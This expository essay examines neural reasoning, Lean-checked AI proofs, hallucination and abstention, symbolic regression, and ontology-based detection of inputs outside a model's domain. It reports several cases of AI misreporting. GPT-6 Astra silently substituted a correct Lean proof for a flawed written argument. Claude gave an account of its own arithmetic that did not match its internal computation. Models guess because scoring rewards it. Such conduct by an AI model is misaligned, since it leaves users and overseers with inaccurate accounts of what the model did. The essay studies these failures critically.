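2. It goes through the facts one by one and adjusts the lists of the individuals in each fact. Several passes let information travel from the kitchen to Mary and on to the apple.
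3. To answer a question, it computes a probability from the lists of the individuals concerned. A probability of 50 per cent or more counts as "true".

Each ontology needs its own network, which learns the effects of the rules from up to 5,000 sets of facts with their correct conclusions. In one test, the network had to work out 28 kinds of family relation from people's genders and parents. It answered 99.9 per cent of the questions about unstated relations correctly, but the right answer to about 98.6 per cent of those questions was "no", because most pairs of people are not, say, great-aunt and nephew. The F1 score, which gives no credit for a correct "no", was 0.976 out of 1. On facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, accuracy was 98.9 per cent and the F1 score was 0.962.

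The network still made thousands of mistakes on the family trees, where a program that applied the rules would have made none. Hohenecker and Lukasiewicz acknowledge this difference but accepted it because networks cope better with faulty data. For example, they deleted one fact from each DBpedia test set, and the network supplied it correctly in 34 per cent of cases. They chose facts that the rules could not derive from the rest, so the network had to supply them by induction. The network gives a probability for both deduced and induced answers, so a user can't tell which answers follow from the facts and which are good guesses.

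### Unfamiliar words and longer chains

A language model doesn't need separate training for each ontology, because the user can state the rules in the prompt. But a model might produce the right conclusion because it has seen similar sentences, without following the rules. Researchers test for this with invented content. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Abulhair Saparov and He He (2022) gave GPT-3 and related models problems about made-up categories such as "wumpuses". The models usually got single steps right, even with nonsense words. They had more trouble with planning. When several valid steps were available, they often took one that led away from the conclusion and then failed to return to the correct proof.

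*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that models judged arguments more accurately when logic and common belief agreed. For example, the argument "all zebras are striped, all striped things are fish, so all zebras are fish" is valid, although its second premise is false. A reasoner influenced by the false conclusion will call the argument invalid, as people often do.

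*ZebraLogic* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested longer deductions with 1,000 puzzles in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, with which pet and so on. The smallest puzzles, with two houses and two attributes, have 4 possible arrangements, and the largest, with six of each, have about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. The models' accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles grew, and neither larger models nor more computation per answer removed the decline.

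We should expect some decline in accuracy on longer chains from any reasoner that makes occasional mistakes. If each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps is right only 37 per cent of the time. Raising the probability per step to 0.999 raises this to 90 per cent. Another remedy is to write ten chains and have a reliable checker pick out a correct one. With 0.99 per step, at least one of the ten will be right about 99 per cent of the time. This only helps if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the writer.

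### The checker supplies the guarantee

Lean, a programming language for writing formal statements and proofs, gives mathematicians such a checker. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", but Lean reports the gap.

Language models now write proofs that pass this test, including proofs of results that were new to mathematicians. In August 2026 OpenAI announced results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, in areas such as sphere packing and group theory. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an unreleased model generated the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each one in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math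 problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the published proofs contain no "sorry". In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI says the solution took about 88 hours to find and another 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

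These proofs are deductions in the strict sense, and far longer than the chains on which earlier models failed. The model finds the steps, but Lean verifies that they are valid, and its check does not depend on how the proof was produced.

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* along with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors.

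OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs that were not verified in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

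The three withdrawals out of 722 don't give an error rate, because experts had examined only part of the collection. OpenAI also hasn't published the thousands of failed attempts, though Sutherland has urged it to. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell how often the model presented a wrong proof as a finished one, or who sorted the good attempts from the bad. An earlier test had a more mixed result. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI judged at least five of its model's ten attempts at research-level problems likely to be correct, and noted that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

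### A checked proof of something else

Lean guarantees the formal proof but not the prose that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this with a short example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, which shows that the theorem is true but does not support the original argument.

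Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it uses five. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no program can do. As a partial remedy, *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, proposes keeping the formal proof close to a very detailed written one so that people can compare selected parts. The checker's reports help with the comparison but can't establish that the two proofs agree.

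The mismatch probably doesn't mean the Navier–Stokes result is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three mathematicians, thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two different proofs. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, because Lean would also verify a proof about the wrong equations. OpenAI's later claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has less support so far. The company has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

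### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

For most questions people ask a language model, no checker like Lean exists. If somebody asks when an obscure footballer was born, the model must either have the answer stored in its weights or recognise that it doesn't. Two research groups have looked inside models for such recognition.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the list as a sum of many patterns, only a few of which are active at once. Such a pattern is a "feature". They searched for features connected with knowledge as follows:

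1. Take the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and ask the model about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace.
2. Call a name "known" if the model gets at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it gets all of them wrong. Discard the rest.
3. Look for features that are active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, for all four kinds of name.

Ferrando and colleagues found both "known" and "unknown" features. To test whether these features influence what the model writes, they increased them artificially. Increasing the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model decline questions about people and films it knew. Increasing the "known" feature made it invent facts about names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The sparse autoencoders came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. The researchers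 infer that this later training used a distinction the model had already learned from predicting text.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated the model with a more interpretable network and traced which features activated or suppressed which others. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default. The name "Michael Jordan" activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". With the invented name "Michael Batkin", the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model wrote that he plays chess.

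The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the model lacks the answer. When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous image classification paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers. The evidence for the mechanism is also limited because Lindsey and colleagues report that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

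Familiarity also reflects a model's training data, not its domain. If a hospital uses a language model to answer questions about its patients, the model's domain includes new patients with unfamiliar names but not Michael Jordan, whose name is familiar. The hospital can state in the prompt which questions the model should answer.

### Why a model guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why base models produce false statements. It compares generating an answer with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

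For a given question, let V be the set of valid answers and E the set of errors. The judging task presents a valid answer half the time, drawn as in the training data, and a random member of E the other half. Any language model can serve as a judge: accept an answer if the model's probability of producing it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If this judge is wrong in a share c of cases, then the share of errors among the answers that the model generates satisfies

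error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it accepts and those answers' share of the training data. The usual training loss tends to keep δ small.

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid answers. The model assigns each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is at most the model's probability of generating an accepted error. The share of valid answers rejected is at most δ more than the model's total probability for everything the judge rejects. That total includes both rejected errors and rejected valid answers, and the valid answers add at most |V|/|E| because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The two shares add up to 2c, so 2c is at most the model's error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

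Suppose a model has no way of knowing a person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong. If the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, each falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is therefore wrong about every valid answer, and c = 1/2. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is also the error rate of random guessing.

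Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. This result concerns the error rate after training on a finite sample, unlike the theorem that true statements alone are generally not enough to build a hallucination detector.

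Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know". Such a program isn't calibrated in their sense, because it doesn't reproduce the distribution of the training text. Further training could make a language model more like this program, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

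They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, then answering gives a better expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it is better to abstain. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.2, so it is better to answer.

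Figures that OpenAI published with the paper show how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model has the higher score if only correct answers count. If each error also loses 1 point, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51.

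### How often models abstain

Abstaining on a hard factual question differs from recognising that a question has no answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the latter in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 collections of questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Others depend on subjective judgement or on facts that have changed since training. The researchers also made unanswerable questions by deleting crucial facts from problems in mathematics and science. For example, a model asked how long a train journey takes, given only the distance, should point out that the speed is missing.

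The researchers tested 20 models and used another language model to judge whether each response abstained. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse, reducing abstention by 24 per cent on average. The harm extended to mathematics and science, the subjects that training focuses on. A carefully written instruction increased abstention but didn't solve the problem. Improving at deduction therefore didn't help the models recognize missing premises. One likely reason is that training problems in mathematics nearly always have an answer, so a model that always gives one earns the most reward.

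Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published a test in November 2025 that penalises guessing. *AA-Omniscience* has 6,000 deliberately hard factual questions on 42 topics and scores models from −100 to 100, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and counting abstentions as zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score at the time, 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so most gave more wrong answers than right ones. Newer models have since replaced all of those in both tests and may do better.

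### Which of Holmberg's claims still hold

The claim that neural networks have no reasoning capabilities is out of date. A network that writes a new proof which Lean accepts has produced a deduction, whether or not it understands the subject. Holmberg could reply that the network learned to write proofs by induction from examples, which is true, but how it learned doesn't affect whether the deduction is valid.

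Holmberg's claim that a network can't produce a scientifically valid explanation also needs revision. A current language model can state Newton's laws, derive the fall time of a stone, and add that the formula assumes negligible air resistance and so fails for a feather. This explanation has the deductive-nomological form he asked for, and we can test it. But he most wanted an explanation of the network's own decisions, and that problem remains. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which is a correct way to add but not how Claude had done it. Inside the model, they found that one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit.

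Language models, like image classifiers, can sometimes identify data from outside their domain, so Holmberg's statement that a network cannot do this is true only in the sense that success is not guaranteed. Gemma's features separated known from unknown names before anyone trained the model to decline questions. But these features track familiarity and can fail on a familiar name, as happened with Karpathy.

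People also still help models, though at different points than before. They decide which questions a model should decline and check that a Lean theorem expresses the intended problem. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare a lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean version, the model found the discrepancy between four and five derivatives in under four minutes, but they had already told it which lemma worried them.

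## Does a system that holds an explicit rule know where the rule stops?

Holmberg compares a neural network with a system that holds a theory, and assumes that the latter could work out where its domain ends. The falling stone example made this look easy, because anyone who derives the fall time from Newton's laws knows that the derivation ignores air. But a program that finds a formula in data doesn't have the derivation.

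In *Exactness at Inference*, a September 2026 preprint, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues compare a program of this kind with neural networks. They chose the true rule themselves, so they could check every answer.

### Recovering a formula from 1,200 points

The rule is f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²). Its value depends only on u = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, so its graph looks like ripples that get closer together further out. The training data are 1,200 points from a quarter ring around the origin, at radii of 1 to 2.2. The test points lie in the same quarter, at radii of 2.2 to 4.

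The program searches for a formula, a method called symbolic regression. It receives the raw coordinates and a fixed list of operators that includes the sine. It combines these into longer and longer expressions and gives each one a score, where lower is better:

score = n · log(mean squared error) + k · log n

Here n is the number of training points and k the number of adjustable parameters, so the second term penalises complicated formulas. The search found sin(x² + y²) itself. Its error on the training points, called the residual, was 8.8 × 10⁻³³, which is just rounding error. The best formula not equivalent to it had a residual about thirty orders of magnitude larger.

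The networks fitted the training points well but failed further out. An ordinary ReLU network had a training loss of 0.00029 and an error of 2.33 at the new radii. A network built from sine units had a training loss 10 to 100 times lower, but its error there was still between 1.10 and 1.31. The true values all lie between −1 and 1, so a program that always answered 0 would have done better than either. One of the networks that best fitted the training data was also among the worst further out, so a low training loss was not evidence that a network had found the rule.

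### Distant points with known answers

The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.283, and the training points cover values of u from 1 to 4.84. At radius 3, u is 9. Subtracting one period gives 2.717, which lies within that range, so the training data already contain the answer, about 0.41, at a radius of about 1.65. Radius 2.5 is closer to the training data, but u there is 6.25, and subtracting a period gives −0.03, which is outside the range, so the same shift doesn't lead to an answer in the training data.

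The same calculation gives the share of test points whose answers are in the training data. The test region runs from u = 4.84 to u = 16, a length of 11.16. Shifting the training range by one period gives 7.28 to 11.12, a length of 3.84, all inside the test region. Shifting it by two periods gives 13.57 to 17.41, of which 2.43 lies inside the test region. The two overlaps cover 56.2 per cent of the test region and contain 56.3 per cent of the points that Rocha and colleagues sampled.

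On these points the formula's error was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The average answer of six separately trained networks (an ensemble) had an error of 4.43. The networks' disagreement was less than a quarter of that error, so it understated how wrong they were.

Distance from the training data was no better as a warning. Points with known answers were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. The networks also disagreed more about the points with known answers (0.78 against 0.57). In a random pair with one point of each kind, the point with a known answer is further away 69 per cent of the time and causes more disagreement 67 per cent of the time. A detector based on either signal would therefore tend to reject points with known answers before it rejected the others.

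The size of this reversal depends on where the test region ends. Bands with known answers alternate with bands without them, and the outermost band happens to have known answers. If the test region had ended at radius 3.68, just before that band, the average distances from the edge of the training region would have been close, at about 0.83 and 0.78. Distance is therefore better described as uninformative in this experiment than as consistently reversed.

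The formula gives the correct value for the other 43.7 per cent of points too, so the 56.3 per cent doesn't mark a border of the rule either. Rocha and colleagues call those points novel because another function with the same period could match all the training points and differ there. But the period came from the formula, which already gives an answer for every point. Anyone who doubts the formula therefore has no independent reason to trust the period.

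### Exactness at inference

Rocha and colleagues explain the difference between the formula and the networks with a criterion they call exactness at inference. Under this criterion, a system generalises outside its training distribution on a given input only if it answers using a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must match those of the process, so that the two agree on every permitted input, not only the sampled ones.

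A computer that multiplies x by x matches the law y = x² everywhere, apart from rounding. A ReLU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 continues in a straight line outside that range. Near x = 3 the curve has a slope of about 6, so the line is roughly 6x − 9. At x = 6 the line gives 27, but the true value is 36. A ReLU network trained on |x| can be right at any distance from its training range, because |x| consists of two straight pieces.

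The criterion applies only to how a system computes its answer. A neural network may help find a formula, provided the system doesn't use the network to evaluate the formula. The answer needn't be yes or no. A probability meets the criterion if the system calculates it exactly, but a network's approximate score doesn't, even when rounded to yes or no.

By this criterion, adding logic to a network isn't enough. Rocha and colleagues compare several neuro-symbolic systems, which combine networks with logical rules:

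- **Logic Tensor Networks** fail. Rules such as "every zebra is striped" become part of the training loss, and a network gives each basic statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. One version multiplies these degrees, so 0.9 for "zebra" and 0.8 for "striped" give 0.72 for "zebra and striped". This is the right probability only if being a zebra and having stripes are independent, which they are not. For an unfamiliar object, the degrees themselves also come from networks fitted to other objects.
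- **Differentiable inductive logic programming** passes. It searches for logical rules by giving candidate rules adjustable weights, which training pushes towards 0 or 1. It then extracts the chosen rule and discards the network. A rule such as "X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z" works for any family, because it mentions no particular person.
- **Tensor Logic**, which expresses rules as calculations on tables of numbers, passes in its strictest setting. This holds only for individuals who already have a place in the tables.

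The extracted grandparent rule still needs facts about who is whose parent. In a system that reads photographs, a network usually supplies such basic facts. Rocha and colleagues describe one such system, DeepProbLog, in which networks estimate the probabilities of basic facts and an exact procedure combines them. An answer is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. If a network classifies a plush zebra in a photograph as a live, striped, horse-like animal, perfect reasoning from that classification still gives the wrong answer.

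Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is not a theorem. It is close to a definition if "generalises" means perfect agreement with the true process, but too strict if it means being accurate enough to be useful. They note that a network whose output levels off can stay close to a law that also levels off, without having learned anything about the region where this happens.

### Who supplied the sine?

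Rocha and colleagues write that nobody supplied the rule's period or its limits of −1 and 1, because both follow from the formula the program found. But people put the sine, which has both properties, on the list of operators.

When they removed it, the search returned a wrong formula without any warning. That formula still beat the other candidates by 64 points on the scoring scale, where a lead of 27 counted as a clear win. With 1,200 training points, even a small advantage in fit adds up to a clear lead. The only sign of a problem was the size of the residual, 0.022. If this is a mean squared error, as the scoring formula suggests, a typical error was about 0.15.

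That sign was easy to read because the training values had almost no measurement error. If the measurements had been off by about 0.15, the wrong formula would have looked adequate. Judging a residual requires knowing how accurate the instruments are.

Even a perfect residual measures the formula's fit only where there are training points. Suppose the true rule were sin(x² + y²) up to radius 2.2 and zero beyond it. The training data would be identical, so the search would return the same formula with the same tiny residual, and the formula would be wrong almost everywhere in the test region. This is Goodman's riddle again. The program returns the simple sine because of its operators and its penalty for complexity, neither of which comes from the data.

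The search may also miss a formula that its operators can express. The number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their length, and Rocha and colleagues cite comparisons in which existing methods failed to find a substantial share of known equations. *AutoSR* (2026) describes a newer system that recovered the exact equation in nine selected cases, but it gives no estimate of how often the system succeeds in general.

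Designers can also build part of a rule into a network. Rocha and colleagues tested networks whose output can't change when the input is rotated around the origin on the rule 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. The error stayed at about 0.05 at new angles but was 4.88 at new distances, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks. The built-in knowledge helped only with the kind of change the designers had anticipated.

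Rocha and colleagues defend explicit rules by pointing out that ordinary networks also depend on their designers' choices, which are spread over the network's structure, its starting weights and the decision when to stop training. A list of operators is easier to inspect, so a critic can notice that the sine function is missing and add it.

### Hooke's law and the overstretched spring

A formula can be correct only within a range that it doesn't specify. Hooke's law gives the force needed to stretch a spring by a length x as F = kx, where k is the spring's stiffness. For a small spring with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, a stretch of 10 centimetres takes 5 newtons. For a stretch of two metres, the formula gives 100 newtons, although the spring would have snapped or turned into a bent wire long before. The elastic limit, beyond which a spring no longer returns to its original length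 and the law eventually fails, can't be derived from F = kx.

A program that applies Hooke's law exactly therefore behaves like the network that returned a stone's fall time for a feather. Rocha and colleagues note that symbolic systems have one advantage, because they give no answer when a premise is missing and can identify which one it is. Without the stiffness, a program can't calculate the force. But the two-metre question supplies both numbers the formula needs, and what the program lacks is a condition that nobody wrote down.

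Someone could add the condition "only if x is at most 0.3 metres", and the program would then reject the two-metre question by deduction. But the number 0.3 has to come from stretching such springs until they fail, or from knowledge of the metal.

A fuller theory can sometimes show where a simpler one becomes inaccurate. Suppose careful measurements show that this spring follows F = 50x − 200x³. The extra term reduces the simple formula's force by 1 per cent at 5 centimetres and by 16 per cent at 20 centimetres. At two metres, however, the fuller formula gives −1,500 newtons, which would mean that the stretched spring pushes outwards. Like the simple formula, it is valid only over a limited range, which it doesn't specify.

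Philosophers of science separate an equation from the claim that something obeys it. According to *Laws of Nature and Their Modal Surface Structure*, F = ma is only mathematics until somebody asserts that physical systems behave that way. Similarly, the equation for free fall becomes a law only when someone adds that it describes freely falling bodies, and that added claim includes the domain.

A rule with a limited domain can still explain things. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that an explanation needs a relationship that continues to hold when somebody changes one of the quantities involved, but that this relationship doesn't have to be an exceptionless law. Hooke's law meets this requirement over a range of lengths, because pulling the spring a little further changes the force by the predicted amount. On this view, Hempel and Oppenheim's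 demand for a general law was too strict.

Some laws may have no such limits. Earman, Roberts and Smith, in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reject the common view that every law of physics holds only "other things being equal". If they are right, a fundamental law could apply to all physical systems, leaving nothing outside its domain to detect. But an engineer using such a law to predict what a particular spring will do would still need premises about that spring, any of which could be false.

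### Facts that license a rule

The philosopher John Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) offers an account of where the limits of a rule come from. It compares two inferences of the same form. One goes from "some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C" to "all samples of bismuth do", and the other from "some samples of wax melt at 91°C" to "all samples of wax do". The first is so safe that chemists rely on a few samples, while the second is weak.

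The inference about bismuth is supported by the fact that bismuth is an element, since samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures, which melt at different temperatures, so that fact doesn't support the inference about wax. Norton concludes that each induction depends on a fact about its subject, which he calls its material postulate, rather than on a universal form of argument. The induction is good only where that fact holds.

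For Hooke's law, the supporting fact might be that steel coils behave elastically under small loads. For the reserve's network, it might be that next month's photographs will resemble last month's. Norton adds that such a fact justifies an induction whether or not anyone knows it. The fact can presumably also stop being true without anyone noticing, for instance when the reserve replaces its cameras, and neither the formula nor the network's weights would change.

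In some cases the background facts are strong enough to turn an induction into a deduction. Newton showed that if a force weakens with distance r as 1/rⁿ, any n other than 2 would make a planet's nearly circular orbit slowly rotate. The orbits appeared fixed, so n had to be 2. As Norton remarks, the risk remains, because the scientist already took it in accepting the background facts. The recovery of the sine formula works in much the same way. The risk lies in assuming that the true rule is among the formulas the program can build. If it is, and almost error-free data exclude all the others, the answer follows.

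Norton recommends moving the risk into facts in this way because people can investigate a particular fact, such as whether a spring is still elastic, more easily than the reliability of induction in general. But the supporting fact usually rests on further inductions, which need supporting facts of their own. Norton leaves open how this regress ends, though he argues that nobody has shown it to be harmful. *The Facts of the Matter*, a reply to Norton, objects that the main disputes about induction concern its standards and aims, which facts alone can't settle. For example, facts about a spring don't determine how much risk of breaking it is acceptable.

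### No complete list of exceptions

However many supporting facts one lists in a rule, somebody can think of another. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who wanted programs to use logic to reason from common sense, calls this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). For example, a person can cross a river in a rowboat if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken, and if they fit each other.

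McCarthy illustrates this with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. A difficult listener suggests walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't rule one out. After hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. None of these possibilities contradicts the puzzle, so deduction from its text can't rule them out.

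McCarthy's remedy is a rule he calls circumscription, which assumes that the only exceptions are those that the known facts require. Let P(x) mean "x prevents the use of the boat", and let A(P) be everything known about such obstacles. For any alternative description Q, the rule permits this step:

if A(Q) is true, and everything that is Q is also P, then everything that is P is also Q

Suppose the known facts mention no obstacle, and let Q be a description that fits nothing. The facts remain true with Q in place of P, and everything that is Q is trivially P. It follows that nothing is P, so the program concludes that the boat will work.

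Unlike a deduction, this conclusion can fail when someone adds premises. If the new premises are that the boat leaks and that a leaky boat can't be used, the program has to withdraw the conclusion. McCarthy therefore calls circumscription a rule of conjecture. It works like a rule of inference in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the text and common sense imply, but its result is only a hypothesis when the river is real.

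Circumscription would let a program use Hooke's law without a complete list of exceptions. Given the rule that the law holds unless something is wrong with the spring, the program would assume that nothing is wrong. It would assume the same about a spring stretched to two metres, unless somebody had told it about elastic limits. The method also requires the program to treat the things that may be wrong with a spring or a boat as entities in its description of the world. McCarthy expected some philosophers and scientists to object to such entities, and challenged them to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without referring to any.

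## Can an ontology draw the border?

Nobody can list every condition on a rule, as McCarthy's boat shows, but a partial list may still catch many mistakes. Designers can write such a list in an ontology, a formal description of a domain, and connect it to neural networks whose outputs describe an input. A program called a reasoner then checks whether those outputs are compatible with the ontology, and the system rejects the input if they aren't. This seems to answer Holmberg, because a rejection follows by deduction from statements that people can read.

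### How a reasoner finds a contradiction

Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, describe a system of this kind. Its rules include the following:

- Every gibbon is a lesser ape, and every lesser ape is an ape.
- No ape is a monkey.
- Every stop sign is red and eight-sided.

The statements about apes imply that no gibbon is a monkey, although nobody wrote that down. Suppose one network classifies the animal in a picture as a gibbon and another classifies it as a monkey. The reasoner derives "ape" from "gibbon", and "not a monkey" from "ape". This contradicts the second classification, so at least one of the statements the reasoner started from must be false.

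Many ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is based on a family of restricted logics called description logics, as *DeepOnto* (2023) explains. The restrictions ensure that a reasoner can always finish. But they also limit OWL to relations between two things at a time and make it hard to handle data that change over time, as Landgrebe and Smith (2019) point out in *Making AI meaningful again*.

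### A blue stop sign

Suppose three separate networks examine a picture of a sign and report its label, colour and shape. For one picture they report "stop sign", "blue" and "eight-sided". The reasoner proceeds as follows:

1. The label is "stop sign", and every stop sign is red, so this sign is red.
2. The ontology also contains the statement that no sign is both red and blue, so this sign isn't blue.
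3. The colour network reported blue, which is a contradiction, so the system rejects the picture.

The second step needs its own premise. Without it, the reasoner would conclude that the sign is both red and blue and detect no contradiction.

The contradiction doesn't show which premise is false. The label may be wrong, or evening light may have caused an error in the colour network's output. The rule may also be wrong, if some town paints its stop signs blue.

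Now suppose the camera records an unfamiliar sign that is red and eight-sided but isn't a stop sign. The label network has no class for it and picks "stop sign" as the closest match. The other networks correctly report "red" and "eight-sided", so the reasoner finds no contradiction and accepts the label. Like the premise about zebras, the rule isn't a full definition. If the designers turned it into one ("a thing is a stop sign if and only if it is red and eight-sided"), the reasoner would not only accept the wrong label but deduce it. They could add that every stop sign carries the word "STOP", but they would need another network to read the word.

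The rules do work well for the earlier example of a stop sign without a pole. They don't mention poles, so a missing pole can't violate them, and the sign passes if the label network recognises it.

### What the ontology doesn't mention

Suppose the ontology describes 43 kinds of road sign, and a camera records a yellow, five-sided sign that fits none of the descriptions. Whether this sign belongs to the domain depends on how the reasoner treats missing information.

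Under the closed-world assumption, a statement counts as false if it doesn't follow from the ontology. Nothing in the ontology implies that the yellow sign belongs to the domain, so the reasoner concludes that it doesn't. Under the open-world assumption, a statement counts as false only if its denial follows. The ontology doesn't imply that the sign belongs to the domain or that it doesn't, so the answer is "unknown". The designers then have to decide how the system should handle such cases, for example by sending them to a person.

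The closed-world assumption gives a complete border, but that border is only as accurate as the ontology's list of signs. If the traffic authority introduces a 44th sign, the reasoner will classify it as outside the domain until somebody updates the ontology. The open-world assumption avoids this mistake but leaves some cases undecided.

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Under Open-World and Closed-World Assumptions*, measured how much the choice of assumption matters for a Logic Tensor Network, which learns from logical rules and examples. They gave it 22 statements such as "dog is a subclass of mammal" and general rules such as "a subclass of a subclass is also a subclass". The network then had to identify every subclass relation among 24 classes. It found all the true ones, but only 44 per cent of the relations it asserted were true.

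Wagner and d'Avila Garcez then assumed that the ontology was complete and added, as false statements, all the relations that didn't follow from it. After this, every relation the network asserted was true, although it missed 7 per cent of the true ones. An ordinary logic program got everything right. The network's improvement fits Gold's theorem, since a learner given only true statements can seldom tell that it has accepted too much.

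### Road signs, primates and fruit

Kirchheim and colleagues tested their system on photographs of 43 kinds of German road sign. Each sign has a prescribed colour and shape, so they could derive the rules and the extra labels from traffic regulations without annotating any photographs by hand. The 43 labels and 40 combinations of colour and shape give 43 × 40 = 1,720 possible reports. The rules permit only 43 of these, one for each kind of sign.

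If a report breaks a rule, the system gives the picture the highest outsider score. Otherwise, the score depends on how confident the networks are, since a picture that breaks no rule may still come from outside. The researchers also ran the same networks without the rules to see what the rules contributed. In two further tests, the members were 16 kinds of primate and 33 kinds of fruit. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

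| Members | Confidence of one network | Several networks, no rules | The same networks with rules | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 0.9904 | 0.9977 | 0.9985 | 0.9696 |
| Primates | 0.9495 | 0.9589 | 0.9219 | 0.9959 |
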